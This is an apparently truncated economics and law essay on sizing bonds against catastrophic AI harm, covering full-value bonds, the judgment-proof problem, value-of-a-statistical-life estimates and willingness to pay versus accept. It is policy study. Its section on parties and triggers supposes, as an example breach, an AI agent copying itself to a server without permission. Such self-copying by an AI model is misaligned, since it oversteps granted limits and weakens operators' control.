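# Putting a dollar figure on civilization-scale harm when sizing bonds

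## Bonds against harm and the problem of their size

A bond, or stake, is money or other assets that a party posts in advance and forfeits if a stated breach or harm occurs. American regulators already require bonds, or other proof of funds or insurance, from companies that drill on public land, carry hazardous waste or construct buildings. Bonds could also apply to AI agents, which are software systems that pursue goals by running code, sending messages or spending money with little supervision. Some people who build such systems fear very large harms. *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil's essay on liability law, notes that the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed a statement that puts the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Anyone who wants a bond against such harm has to decide its size, and the obvious way is to put a dollar figure on the harm.

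### The parties and the trigger

An agent could post its own bond by locking up funds it controls, such as payments it has collected for its work. The bond could also come from its operator, the person or company that gives it tasks and permissions, or from its developer, the company that trained the underlying model. The choice matters because a bond reduces risk only if the prospect of losing it motivates someone who can reduce that risk. An operator can restrict what the agent may access but usually cannot retrain it. A developer can test and retrain the model but may never learn what a particular operator asked it to do. A bond from the agent's own funds deters harm only if the prospect of losing money affects the agent's choices, which cannot be assumed.

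A regulator, a court, or an escrow agent (a neutral party that keeps money until stated conditions are met) could hold the bond, as could a blockchain program that releases the funds by rule. The terms can set the trigger as a harm (deaths, or damage above a set sum) or as a breach, such as an AI agent copying itself to a server without permission, whether or not damage follows. Breaches are more frequent and often easier to prove, but harm is the simpler trigger to analyze because it provides a natural benchmark for the size of the bond.

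### The full-value rule

Let H be the harm, p its probability and B the bond, and suppose that the poster loses B if the harm occurs and pays nothing else. The expected harm, meaning the probability of a harm multiplied by its size, is pH. The poster's expected loss is pB. The poster therefore faces the whole social cost only when B = H. A company that has a 1% chance of causing a $2 million oil spill gives these two lines:

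- Expected harm to everyone else: 0.01 × $2,000,000 = $20,000.
- Expected loss to the company with B = $2,000,000: 0.01 × $2,000,000 = $20,000.

With a bond of only $200,000, the company's expected loss falls to $2,000. Suppose a better valve costs $8,000 and halves the chance of a spill. The valve is worth buying because it removes $10,000 of expected harm. A company with a full-value bond will install it, since that cuts the company's expected loss by $10,000, but a company with the smaller bond will not, since it would save only $1,000.

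*Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell 2005) models the general case. Let x be the cost of care, p(x) the probability of harm (which falls as care rises), h the harm and y the injurer's assets. Society bears x + p(x)h, but the injurer bears only x + p(x)·min(y, h), because he can't pay more than he has. The best level of care for society is where one more dollar of care reduces expected harm by one dollar, or −p′(x)h = 1. An injurer with y below h stops where −p′(x)y = 1, so he takes too little care. He is also too willing to take up the activity, because he weighs his gain against a cost that leaves out part of the harm. A posted bond B replaces y in these formulas, and setting B = h corrects both errors.

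The rule is attractive because the regulator has to estimate H but not p or the cost of any precaution. The poster, who presumably knows more about both, estimates them with its own money at stake.

Costanza and Perrings (1990), in *A flexible assurance bonding system for improved environmental management*, applied the rule to environmental damage. They proposed that a firm pay directly for the damage it was known to cause and also post a bond equal to the best current estimate of the largest damage it might cause in future. The bond would sit in an interest-bearing escrow account, and the firm would get it back, with part of the interest, only by proving that the suspected damage had not happened and would not happen. Cornwell and Costanza (1994), in *An experimental analysis of the effectiveness of an environmental assurance bonding system*, add that the regulator would set the worst case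 with advice from independent scientists. If the actual damage came to less than the bond, the firm would recover the difference, which keeps the rule workable for harms that vary in size. Cornwell and Costanza trace the environmental bond to fees on the use of materials, first proposed in 1971 and 1972.

Cornwell and Costanza also tested the idea with a computer game. Volunteers ran a firm for 60 simulated years, choosing how much to produce and how much to spend on cutting waste. At a random point between years 20 and 40, the game switched from charging for damage afterwards to requiring a bond beforehand. In preliminary results, players earned more profit per unit of waste under the bond. This evidence is thin because the units were arbitrary and the bond always came second, so practice may account for some of the gain. In *Limits to Environmental Bonds*, Shogren, Herriges and Govindasamy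 complained that advocates had worked out the benefits of such bonds but made little systematic effort to explore their limits.

The American bonds that Cornwell and Costanza list cover plugging disused injection wells, restoring land after oil and gas leases, and the use of public roads by logging companies. Contractors can price these jobs, so H is easy to find and not very large. The deposit on a glass bottle, their simplest example, may well be lower than the cost of the worst way to dispose of the bottle. It still works because it only has to make returning the bottle to the shop worthwhile.

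Shavell gives a more formal reason for going below full value. In his 2005 model, the state bars people from an activity unless they own a minimum level of assets, and the best minimum is strictly less than the harm, h. If the state lowers the minimum slightly from h, the people it newly admits still have nearly the full harm at stake. Those who should have stayed out therefore do almost no net damage, while those whose gains exceed the expected harm bring a real benefit that the stricter rule had blocked. The result depends on some people having worthwhile projects but too little money to meet a minimum of h. A company that expects large profits can often raise a bond from investors, which weakens the argument in its case unless the required sum is more than investors have.

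### When the harm exceeds what the poster owns

Without a bond, the law usually relies on liability after the fact, in which the victims sue and the injurer pays. Lawyers call a party judgment-proof if it cannot pay the damages a court could award against it. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, in *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, place Summers's *Case of the Disappearing Defendant* (1983) among the first analyses of how being judgment-proof affects precaution, along with work by Landes and Posner and by Shavell. They also distinguish defendants who cannot pay from defendants who are not caught, two problems that the literature had conflated. A bond addresses the first problem up to its amount, B. It helps with the second only if, as Costanza and Perrings wanted, the poster must prove that no harm occurred in order to get the money back. The second problem could be serious for software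 agents that may act through many accounts at once.

*The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) describes how injurers disregard liability beyond what they can pay. An injurer with $30,000 treats an accident that creates $100,000 of liability exactly like one that creates $30,000, because he loses $30,000 either way. In Shavell's larger example, an electric utility with $100 million in assets may decide to build a nuclear plant that could cause billions in losses. The utility might build the plant when it should not, and might also spend too little on safety afterward.

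Suppose a firm worth $10 billion has a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion of damage. The expected harm is $10 billion, but the firm's expected loss is only $100 million because it can lose no more than it is worth. A $1 billion safety program that halves the probability would remove $5 billion of expected harm but save the owners only $50 million, so owners who care only about money will turn it down. The firm takes only as much care as it would if the most damage it could do were $10 billion.

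Such firms tend not to buy insurance that would put an insurer's capital behind the harm, and Shavell shows why. If the injurer with $30,000 buys $100,000 of coverage, seven-tenths of his premium pays for losses he would never have borne. In the model, risk-averse injurers buy no coverage when their assets are below a critical level, and risk-neutral ones never buy it when their assets are below the harm. The law can require coverage, but its effect on care then depends heavily on whether the insurer can observe how careful its client is. The premium rewards care if the insurer can observe it; otherwise coverage weakens the client's motive to take care, as would a bond that someone else funds for the poster.

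A bond also closes a gap left by a requirement to own assets. Under such a requirement, the owner keeps control of the assets and, as Shavell notes, may be able to shield them from liability. Boyd, who reviewed American rules on financial assurance, justified requiring proof of funds in advance on the grounds that abandoned environmental obligations are common.

Ramakrishnan applies this reasoning to AI developers in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (*Yale Journal on Regulation*, 2026). He compares two rules of tort law, which lets injured people sue for compensation. Under strict liability, an injurer pays even if it took reasonable care, while under negligence it pays only if it didn't. He gives the example of a developer with assets of less than $1 trillion that can release a model in one of two ways. One carries a 1% risk of $1 trillion in damage, and the other is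 more profitable but carries a 1% risk of $5 trillion in damage. Under strict liability, the developer has no reason to choose the safer release, because either disaster would take everything it has.

In his second example, a developer with $5 billion in assets could cause a $200 billion catastrophe and can choose among increasingly expensive safety regimes. The last two columns below are calculated from his figures.

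| Safety regime | Cost | Probability of catastrophe | Cost plus expected loss with $200 billion at stake | Cost plus expected loss with $5 billion at stake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 2% | $4,000 million | $100 million |
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $2,010 million | $60 million |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $1,050 million | $75 million |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $400 million | $205 million |

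The comprehensive regime is cheapest when the whole harm is at stake, but the basic one is cheapest when only $5 billion is. Ramakrishnan concludes that negligence is the better rule, because a developer that takes more care has a better chance of escaping liability altogether, and the company's lawyers can press that point on its management. He thinks this gives the developer a significant incentive to adopt even the comprehensive regime, but by his own numbers the incentive is too weak. A developer with the basic regime has an expected loss of $50 million, so that is the most complete immunity from suit is worth to it. This would cover the move to the advanced regime, which costs another $40 million, but not the comprehensive regime, which costs another $190 million. No rule that threatens only the developer's assets can make it worthwhile for the developer to spend more than the probability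 of harm times those assets.

The ranking of the two rules is also disputed. *On the Judgment Proof Problem* finds that negligence produces more care when care takes effort rather than money, as in Shavell's model, and that strict liability produces more when care costs money. Safety staff and computing time cost money, so the second result seems to fit AI developers better. Ramakrishnan also calls liability after the fact inadequate and wants regulation that applies before release, so he does not rely on negligence alone.

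A bond could raise the developer's stake above $5 billion, and in this example the comprehensive regime becomes its cheapest choice once the stake passes $37.5 billion, less than a fifth of the $200 billion harm. But at that stake the developer would put the total cost of its project at about $240 million instead of the true $400 million, so it would go ahead with a project worth $300 million that ought to stop. A regulator also could not find the $37.5 billion threshold without knowing what each precaution costs and how well it works. A bond for the full $200 billion would avoid both problems, if someone could post it.

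### The scale of harms

Three sizes of harm matter here. A mass-casualty harm kills thousands to hundreds of millions of people but leaves civilization functioning. At the low end, Ramakrishnan imagines a model that can attack critical infrastructure on its own and cause thousands of deaths or billions of dollars in property damage. In a global collapse, many people survive, but the world economy and most governments break down. Extinction kills everyone alive and so prevents all later generations.

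The judgment-proof problem arises at the low end of this scale. Weil judges that a million deaths would bankrupt the responsible company and exceed any plausible insurance policy, so further harm would make no difference to its finances. At higher levels of harm, collapse could leave no courts to hear a claim, and extinction would leave nobody to bring one. Posting money in advance solves only the bankruptcy problem, since a forfeited bond still needs a holder to enforce it and someone to receive the money.

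The dollar figures for such harms include number names that few people use daily. A billion is 10⁹, or a one followed by nine zeros. A trillion (10¹²), a quadrillion (10¹⁵) and a quintillion (10¹⁸) are each a thousand times the one before. An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so a quintillion dollars is nine orders of magnitude more than a billion.

Whether anyone could post a full-value bond against these harms depends on how large H is in each case and on how much capital insurers, companies and states hold. For the largest harms, that capital falls far short of H on any of the usual valuations, so the practical question is what a smaller bond, sized to expected harm, could still achieve.

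## Pricing deaths by the value of a statistical life

Sizing a full-value bond against mass death requires a price per death. Governments already use one, called the value of a statistical life (VSL), to decide whether a safety rule is worth its cost. The VSL is the amount people pay for a small reduction in the risk of death, divided by the size of that reduction.

Suppose that 100,000 people each pay $142 to remove a 1-in-100,000 risk of dying this year. Without the payment, one of them on average would have died. The VSL comes out the same for one person or for the group:

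- One person: $142 ÷ (1/100,000) = $14.2 million.
- The group: $142 × 100,000 people = $14.2 million to avoid one expected death.

The life is "statistical" because nobody knows in advance whose it is. None of the 100,000 has agreed to die for $14.2 million, and most could never raise that sum to save themselves. Hubbell and Krupnick (2026), in *How the US Environmental Protection Agency Got It Wrong About Monetizing Benefits*, insist for this reason that the VSL is not the value of a human life. It is the rate at which people trade money for small changes in risk. Whether the same rate holds when everyone is at risk is a separate question.

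### Wages and surveys

Economists get most of their estimates from the labor market. Dangerous jobs tend to pay more than safe ones that need similar skills, and the difference gives a price for the extra risk. In the simplest version, the economist fits this equation to data on many workers:

w = a + br + other terms

Here w is yearly pay, r is the yearly chance of a fatal accident at work, and the other terms cover factors such as education and experience. The coefficient b is the VSL. If a job pays $1,000 a year more than a similar job and carries an extra 1-in-10,000 yearly chance of a fatal accident, b is $10 million.

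This method has several weaknesses. Economists often know the death rate in a worker's industry or occupation but not in his particular job, so r is inaccurate. Dangerous jobs may also be dirty or exhausting, in which case b includes some pay for those conditions. But people who mind danger least are the most likely to take these jobs, so their wages may understate what everyone else would demand. A worker who doesn't know about a risk can't demand extra pay for it.

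The alternative is a survey, in which an interviewer describes a risk and asks what the respondent would pay to reduce it. The US Consumer Product Safety Commission gave an example in the Federal Register (2024): if 10,000 people would each pay $900 to cut their yearly risk of death by 0.01 percentage points, the VSL is $9 million. Surveys can cover people without jobs and risks that no job carries. But respondents don't actually pay, and many people struggle with small probabilities. Someone who offers $142 for either a 1-in-100,000 or a 1-in-10,000 cut in risk has a VSL of $14.2 million by the first answer and $1.42 million by the second.

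The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) lists 26 estimates of the value of a statistical life in its guide for analysts, *Mortality Risk Valuation Estimates* (2024). They range from $1.34 million to $30.23 million in 2022 dollars. Twenty-one come from wages, and the five from surveys all lie between $2.69 million and $8.51 million. Kniesner and Leeth obtained $1.34 million from American wages, $7.39 million from Australian wages and $17.02 million from Japanese wages. EPA fits a probability distribution to the 26 estimates and takes its mean, $10.7 million, with a standard deviation of $7.2 million. The studies date from 1974 to 1991, and EPA acknowledges that most may contain considerable measurement error and that they may reflect obsolete preferences.

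The OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, based its *Recommended VSL estimates for policy analysis* on studies from 2009 to 2023, giving more weight to the more precise estimates and removing extreme outliers. The choice between surveys and observed behavior made no significant difference to the results. The new evidence and methods raised the recommended value for member countries to $7.1 million, compared with $4.6 million for the 2012 recommendation adjusted to 2022 prices and incomes.

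Neither method is much help in valuing deaths from catastrophes. EPA lists eight features of a risk that affect how people perceive it, including whether it is voluntary, catastrophic, new and controllable. A disaster caused by AI agents would differ from an ordinary workplace accident on all four. People might pay more to avoid such a death, but EPA's scientific advisers found that the evidence supports adjustments only for the timing of a risk, including income growth over time. A regulator who wanted to add a premium for catastrophe would therefore have to set it without adequate evidence.

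### Official values

The highest of the central values below is $14.2 million, from the US Department of Transportation (DOT). DOT's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021), which the department updates each year, gives this value for analyses with a base year of 2025. *HHS Standard Values for Regulatory Analysis, 2026* (Kearsley, 2026), from the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), gives a central value of $14.1 million, with a low value of $6.6 million and a high value of $21.5 million.

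| Body | Population | Central VSL | Prices of |
|---|---|---|---|
| DOT | United States | $14.2 million | 2025 |
| HHS | United States | $14.1 million | 2025 |
| EPA | United States | $10.7 million | 2022 |
| OECD | United States | $8.5 million | 2022 |
| OECD | European Union | $8.4 million | 2022 |
| OECD | OECD members | $7.1 million | 2022 |
| OECD | World | $2.7 million | 2022 |

Inflation accounts for only part of the differences between the American figures. DOT's value for 2022 was $12.5 million, 47% higher than the OECD's value for an American death that year.

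Agencies' VSLs also rise over time. HHS started from a literature review's midpoint of $9.0 million for 2013 and raises that figure each year for inflation and growth in real earnings. It projects a central value of $15.6 million in 2035, not counting future inflation. DOT's value rose by 56% between 2012 and 2025. If a law fixed a bond at a dollar amount, the bond would fall well behind the VSL within a decade or two, so a rule that refers to the current VSL would work better.

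### Deaths in poorer countries

Many countries have few VSL studies or none, so analysts carry over values from elsewhere with a formula:

VSL in country A = VSL in country B × (income per head in A ÷ income per head in B)^e

The exponent e is the income elasticity, or the percentage by which the VSL rises when income rises by 1%. The OECD recommends an elasticity of 1, which makes the VSL proportional to income. It also recommends testing the result with 0.5 for rich countries and 1.5 for low- and middle-income ones, because the elasticity may be higher where incomes are lower.

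The choice makes a huge difference for very poor countries. Take the OECD's American value of $8.5 million and a country with one-hundredth of American income per head:

| Elasticity | VSL in the poor country |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | $850,000 |
| 1 | $85,000 |
| 1.5 | $8,500 |

The OECD advises analysts to start from the average of the smallest group to which a country belongs, which in this case would mean a shorter extrapolation than starting from the American value. It warns that the results are especially uncertain for very poor and very rich countries. According to the OECD's *Mortality Risk Valuation in Policy Assessment*, the average is about $1 million for low- and middle-income countries. Adjusting for the number of people who live in poorer countries lowered the OECD's global estimate from $5.5 million to $2.7 million.

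The usual defense of these differences is that the VSL measures what people would give up for safety. A family that lives on $800 a year can't spare $142 to remove a 1-in-100,000 risk of death, and if it had the money, it would rather buy food. A government that valued such a family's safety at the American rate would spend money on reducing small risks when its citizens need that money for other things. Still, many people find it abhorrent that the formula counts a death in a poor country as a hundredth of a death in a rich one, however well it predicts spending.

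The defense is much weaker for bonds, because it assumes that the people at risk also pay for the protection. With a bond, a company pays, and its potential victims may live in another country. The fact that they could pay little for their own safety doesn't entitle the company to post a smaller bond. The formula would also reward companies for moving dangerous projects to places where only poor people would die. At an elasticity of 1, a bond against a million deaths would be $8.5 trillion in the United States and $85 billion in the poor country, a 99% reduction.

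Regulators sometimes use one value for everybody. EPA's advisers support raising the VSL as incomes grow, but not varying it between richer and poorer people at any given time. The OECD prefers separate national values by default, but accepts that a single value may suit the European Union and policies against air pollution or climate change that affect several countries. A bond against a worldwide catastrophe is more like a climate policy than a road-safety program in one country.

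### Deaths of children

In 2024, the Consumer Product Safety Commission adopted guidance that set the VSL for children at twice the adult value. In its Federal Register notice, the commission cited surveys in which people would pay more to protect children than adults. It also argued that wage studies cannot determine the VSL for children, since children don't have jobs or control money. The commissioners approved the notice by three votes to two.

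The commission withdrew the guidance on February 24, 2026. Its withdrawal notice in the Federal Register (2026) puts the child value at $26 million, far above the single figure that other agencies each use for all ages. The commission now considered the evidence too thin. It came from a handful of surveys, including some of parents in Milan and in Orlando, Florida. Some of the differences between adults and children were not statistically significant, and none of the surveys concerned consumer products. The guidance also implied that a person's VSL halves at 18. The commission added that doubling the value could look like an attempt to inflate the benefits of regulation.

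The criticism of the evidence seems sound. Lisa Robinson, who co-wrote the literature review the commission relied on, told it in 2023 that the size of the difference was uncertain. But the weakness of the evidence for a ratio of two doesn't support a ratio of one, so the withdrawal leaves open what the ratio should be.

Valuing children's lives more highly than adults' has relatively little effect on the size of a catastrophe bond. About three in ten people are under 18, so doubling the value of their lives would raise the total for a disaster that struck all ages equally by about 30%. Choosing between the American VSL and the world average changes the total by a factor of about five.

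### The EPA's decision to stop pricing deaths

EPA made a more radical change in January 2026, when it stopped putting a dollar value on the deaths and illnesses caused by two air pollutants, fine particles and ozone. It announced the change in a rule on combustion turbines, which many power stations use to generate electricity from gas. EPA (2026) estimates that the rule will save operators between $33.8 million and $87.0 million over eight years, at a 3% discount rate, but reports the effect on pollution only in tons. Emissions of nitrogen oxides, which help to form both pollutants, would rise by 41 to 88 tons in 2027 and fall by 15 to 296 tons in 2032. Readers can't tell from these figures how the health effects compare in size with the savings.

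The Regulatory Review's *Valuing the Benefits of Reducing Fine Particles* (2026) quotes EPA's main reason for going without dollar values, which was that its earlier estimates had given the public "a false sense of precision". EPA objected to single best estimates where the science is uncertain. It also questioned two kinds of benefit it used to count: gains from cleaning air that already meets national standards, and cuts in fine particles or ozone that are a side effect of rules on other pollutants. It intends to leave out dollar values until it has enough confidence in its models.

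Hubbell and Krupnick, who work at the research institution Resources for the Future, answer each of these points:

- **Uncertainty.** EPA has published ranges and sensitivity tests alongside its best estimates for decades, and outside scientists reviewed its methods repeatedly. Costs are uncertain too, yet EPA still reports them in dollars and gives their uncertainty only six lines.
- **Air that meets the standards.** A national standard is a policy choice about acceptable risk. Most of the experts whom EPA consulted saw no level of fine particles below which deaths stop.
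- **Side effects.** Society gains from a prevented death whether or not the rule aimed at it. The United States adopted a 55-mile-an-hour speed limit in 1974 to save fuel, and the limit also reduced deaths on the roads.
- **The VSL.** Hundreds of studies and many official reviews support it, and the remaining uncertainty is small enough for policy.

The last answer is more confident than the spread of estimates warrants, but the general point holds. An analyst who compares costs in dollars with unpriced deaths has no common unit for weighing them, and the deaths can easily count for nothing. In 2024, when EPA still priced deaths, it tightened the standard for fine particles. It expected to prevent up to 4,500 early deaths in 2032 and put the net health benefits at up to $46 billion. At $10.7 million each, 4,500 deaths come to about $48 billion, so the price per death must account for most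 of such a total.

The change matters less legally than the outcry suggested. The law firm briefing *Debate Erupts Over EPA Cost-Benefits Math* (Arnold & Porter, 2026) points out that the Clean Air Act generally tells EPA to set limits without weighing industry's costs against the dollar value of health. The duty to compare the two comes from presidential orders that courts don't enforce. EPA's stated doubts are also more about how many deaths the pollution causes than about the dollar value of each death.

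A regulator who sets a bond can't follow EPA's example of listing deaths separately from the dollar total. A rule on turbines can take effect without a price on deaths, but a company has to post a definite number of dollars. If the price per death is uncertain, the regulator can calculate a range and justify a choice within it.

### The price multiplied by the number of deaths

The simplest estimate of the harm H from a catastrophe is the number of deaths times the VSL. The table uses DOT's $14.2 million and the OECD's world average of $2.7 million, without correcting for the three years between their price levels.

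| Deaths | At $14.2 million each | At $2.7 million each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | $14.2 trillion | $2.7 trillion |
| 100 million | $1.42 quadrillion | $270 trillion |
| 8.2 billion (everyone alive) | $116 quadrillion | $22 quadrillion |

The world average fits a disaster whose victims are spread across countries in proportion to population. If all the victims were in low- and middle-income countries, a million deaths would be valued at about $1 trillion, using the OECD's average for that group. The table leaves out injuries, lost property and, for extinction, everyone who would have lived later.

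The choice of VSL, though long disputed, affects the totals less than the number of deaths does. At the low and high HHS values, the deaths of everyone alive come to $54 quadrillion and $176 quadrillion. The lowest and highest of EPA's 26 estimates give $11 quadrillion and $248 quadrillion, a factor of about 23. The number of deaths in the table varies by a factor of 8,200. A regulator who wants a better estimate of H should therefore spend more effort on estimating how many people could die than on choosing a VSL.

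If analysts derive every country's VSL from one starting value using an income elasticity of 1, the total value of all lives in the world depends on world income but not on population. Each VSL is then the same multiple, m, of income per head. For a country with N people and total income Y, the value of all its lives is N × m × (Y/N), which equals mY, so the total for the world is m times world income. A planet with twice as many people and the same total income would get the same figure for extinction, although twice as many people would die. With a single VSL for everyone, the figure would double with the population.

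### Posner's lower value per life

Richard Posner, an American judge and legal scholar, considered this multiplication in his book *Catastrophe* (2004). According to The Harvard Crimson, he started from a median VSL of $7 million for American workers, which the economists Viscusi and Aldy had reported in 2003. Multiplying that by the world population at the time, roughly 6 billion, gives $42 quadrillion. Posner thought $7 million per life was too high for this purpose, for two reasons.

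His first reason was that the same method would give much lower values in poor countries, where people may have to accept dangerous work. This is the income adjustment again, and according to the Crimson, many readers are likely to find it repugnant enough to reject the whole approach.

Posner's second reason was that people put a lower value on their lives as the risk of death becomes more remote. Most people would want an enormous sum, perhaps billions of dollars, to play Russian roulette with a one-in-six chance of death. Yet at some point they won't pay any more for a slightly better seat belt. Posner argued that people find minuscule probabilities so hard to grasp that they would ignore the smallest risks and demand no compensation for bearing them. The VSL implied by their behavior would then fall toward zero, and the total would fall in proportion. At an illustrative $70,000 per life,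 which is not Posner's figure, 6 billion deaths would come to $420 trillion.

The philosopher Peter Singer called this second argument "bizarre" in a review of the book, while the Crimson found it rather intuitive. It may well describe how people behave, but it is a poor reason to require a smaller bond. If people ignore a risk because they can't grasp its probability, their behavior reflects that mistake and not a low regard for their own lives.

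The argument also counts the remoteness of the risk twice, because a low probability already reduces the expected loss of the company posting the bond. Suppose an experiment has a one-in-a-million chance of killing 6 billion people. At $7 million per life, the expected harm is $42 billion, so a $1 billion precaution that removes the risk is worth buying. If the regulator cuts the value per life to $70,000 because the risk is so remote, a bond covering all 6 billion deaths at that value gives the company an expected loss of only $420 million, and the company will refuse the precaution.

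## Why a price for small risks fails when everyone is at risk

The VSL is the slope of a curve at one point, where the risk of death is small. Multiplying that slope by a much larger risk treats the curve as a straight line. At DOT's $14.2 million, this implies that a person would pay $142,000 to remove a 1% risk of dying this year and $14.2 million to escape certain death. Most people could pay neither sum, since the median American household owned about $95,000 in 2016 (Census figure in Hammitt 2020, *Valuing mortality risk in the time of covid-19*).

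### A formula for large risks

The line bends because each dollar a person gives up hurts more than the last. Someone who loses a tenth of a year's consumption eats out less, while someone who loses nine-tenths goes hungry. Economists represent this with a utility function, which gives the satisfaction from each level of consumption. They often use the natural logarithm, under which a 10% cut in consumption hurts a rich person and a poor person equally.

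Suppose a person consumes c this year and has a chance d of dying at the end of it. Let W be the utility she expects from the rest of her life if she survives. She can remove the risk by giving up a share x of this year's consumption. The most she would give up leaves her exactly as well off as if she had kept her money and run the risk:

ln(c(1 − x)) + W = ln(c) + (1 − d)W

Cancelling ln(c) and W leaves −ln(1 − x) = dW. When the risk is tiny, −ln(1 − x) almost equals x, so she pays xc = dWc. Dividing that payment by the risk gives the VSL, so V = Wc. Replacing W with V/c gives a formula for risks of any size:

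x = 1 − exp(−d·V/c)

With a VSL of $10 million and yearly consumption of $50,000, V/c is 200.

| Risk removed | Share of a year's consumption, simple product | Share, large-risk formula | Payment per expected death |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 2% | 2% | $9.9 million |
| 0.1% | 20% | 18% | $9.1 million |
| 1% | 200% | 86% | $4.3 million |
| 10% | 2,000% | almost 100% | $500,000 |

The simple product is a fair guide up to a risk of about 0.1%. At 1%, it equals two years' consumption, which the person would have to pay out of a single year's. For certain death, the formula gives $50,000, which is all the money she has available to spend that year. She could pay more by selling a house or borrowing, but never more than her wealth and credit.

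Hall, Jones and Klenow (2020), in *Trading Off Consumption and COVID-19 Deaths*, applied the same reasoning to the pandemic. They assumed a death rate of 0.81%, an average of 14.5 lost years per victim, and a value for each year of life of six years' consumption. Multiplying these gives 0.0081 × 14.5 × 6, or 70.5% of one year's consumption. The figure fell to 41% when they allowed for each further cut in consumption hurting more than the last, using a utility function with more curvature than the logarithm. The logarithmic formula would give 51%. They also cite an estimate by Zingales, who made no such allowance and assumed more deaths and more lost years. He valued the lives at $65 trillion, more than four times what Americans consume in a year.

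Even the corrected figures may be too high. Hammitt applied a similar model to a person with $60,000 of wealth, a VSL of $10 million and a 1% chance of dying within the year. That person would pay $990 to cut the risk by 1 in 10,000, over $9,000 to cut it by 1 in 1,000, and over $48,000 to remove it. He finds the last figure implausible, since a household with an income of about $60,000 spends $18,600 a year on housing and $7,200 on food. One explanation he considers is that people refuse to spend more than a fixed share of their budget on safety, perhaps a fifth.

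He also considers whether the model is right and people would spend almost everything. In a survey he cites, respondents imagined having a fatal disease and chose between treatments with different chances of cure and of bankruptcy. On average, they valued an increase in the chance of cure five times as much as an equal increase in the chance of avoiding bankruptcy. Respondents didn't have to pay, so this is weak evidence, but direct evidence on large risks is scarce.

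### Paying to avoid a risk and being paid to bear it

Willingness to pay is the most a person would give up to avoid a risk. Willingness to accept is the least she would take to bear it. The same model gives both. If she receives a payment equal to a multiple y of her yearly consumption in return for running the risk, she breaks even when

ln(c(1 + y)) + (1 − d)W = ln(c) + W

which gives y = exp(d·V/c) − 1. With the same numbers as before:

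| Risk | Most she would pay to remove it | Least she would take to bear it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | $990 | $1,010 |
| 0.1% | $9,060 | $11,100 |
| 1% | $43,200 | $319,000 |
| 10% | just under $50,000 | $24 trillion |

The two measures nearly agree for small risks, so an agency that writes rules about car seats can ignore the difference. But for a 10% risk, they differ by a factor of almost 500 million.

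The $24 trillion is finite only because logarithmic utility keeps rising with wealth without limit. Many economists think that the benefit of money levels off. In the function that Hall and colleagues used, a year of unlimited consumption is only a sixth better than a year at today's level. Suppose someone offers a person unlimited riches for the rest of her life in return for a chance d of dying now. She gains only if (1 − d) × 7/6 is more than 1, which requires d to be below one in seven. No sum of money would persuade her to take a larger risk, such as the one-in-six chance of death in Posner's Russian roulette.

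This calculation omits anything she might want to leave to her children. A parent might accept near-certain death if her children received a large enough payment, but that motive disappears if the same event would kill them too.

### Which measure suits a bond

Willingness to pay is usually the relevant measure if a company has a right to impose a risk, because its potential victims would have to pay the company not to. If they have a right to be left alone, the company has to buy their consent, so the relevant measure is usually the sum they would accept. Tort law broadly recognizes the victims' right in cases of serious injury. A bond against harm that a company imposes on strangers should therefore start from willingness to accept.

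Willingness to pay also gives a perverse result for large disasters. By the formula, people would pay $9.9 million per expected death to remove a 0.01% risk but only $50,000 per death to escape certain death. A bond sized this way would be smaller per victim when death was certain, only because the victims would have no more money to offer. It would also be smaller for poor victims, a problem already raised by the income adjustment to the VSL.

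Willingness to accept also has drawbacks. If one person in a million would refuse every sum, the total for the population has no limit, and no company can post a bond to cover it. People impose risks on strangers whenever they drive, and nobody thinks drivers need every pedestrian's consent. Willingness to pay is at least finite, and it suits a government program whose beneficiaries fund it through taxes, because a program that costs more than they would pay leaves them worse off.

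The lack of a limit is less of an objection when the risk is large. If no payment would persuade people to accept a 10% chance of death, the sensible response is to prohibit the activity, since any finite bond would let a company buy something its victims would not sell. When the risk is small, the choice of measure hardly matters. An act with a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone exposes each person to a one-in-a-million risk of death, which is worth about $10 on either measure. Dividing $10 by that probability gives $10 million per person. The ordinary VSL therefore still applies, even to extinction, if the added probability is small and people care only about their own deaths.

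### One person's death and everyone's

People care about their families' deaths as well as their own. A worker on a dangerous site expects his family to outlive him and probably to inherit something. Suppose he accepts $1,000 for a 1-in-10,000 chance of his own death, and his employer then offers the same sum for an equal chance that he, his wife and his children all die. He would surely ask for more, perhaps more than $1,000 per person.

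Hammitt's model shows where this enters the VSL:

V = (utility if alive − utility of a bequest) ÷ expected value of an extra dollar

A person who dies in an ordinary accident can leave money to heirs, and the value of that bequest reduces the numerator of the VSL. In an extinction, nobody is left to inherit, so the bequest is worth nothing. If leaving a bequest is a fifth as good as surviving, losing that value raises the numerator from 0.8 to 1 and the VSL by about 25%. This small correction accounts for the lost inheritance but leaves out the deaths of the heirs.

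Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, add an argument from evolution. A species can survive the deaths of individuals because others reproduce, but it can't recover if every member dies at once. Evolution should therefore favor more caution about shared risks than about individual ones. If human preferences follow that pattern, wages for dangerous work understate what people would demand to accept a risk to everyone, though the argument doesn't show by how much.

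### Ordinary cost-benefit analysis of extinction

Some writers ask how much a society should spend to reduce a catastrophic risk, rather than what price to put on each death. Shulman and Thornley, in *Longtermism's Limited Role*, argue that standard cost-benefit analysis already justifies much more spending than governments undertake. They think the argument from longtermism, the view that the interests of people in the far future should weigh heavily in decisions today, goes too far because it would also require extreme sacrifices from people now alive, which a democratic government can't demand.

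A program that cut each American's risk of death by 0.1 percentage points would be worth $14,200 per person at DOT's value of a statistical life. Multiplying the risk reduction by that value still roughly works for a risk of this size. The 0.1 is the weak point, because nobody has data on extinction comparable to engineers' measurements of how many deaths a guardrail prevents.

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, includes that weakness in his model. A representative person divides income between consumption and spending that lowers a one-time risk of extinction. The best amount satisfies

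s/(1 − s) = η × δ × Ṽ

where s is the share of income spent on prevention. The elasticity η is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%, δ is the remaining risk, and Ṽ is the value of future life in years of current consumption. His main case makes these assumptions:

- The risk is 1% and falls due in ten years.
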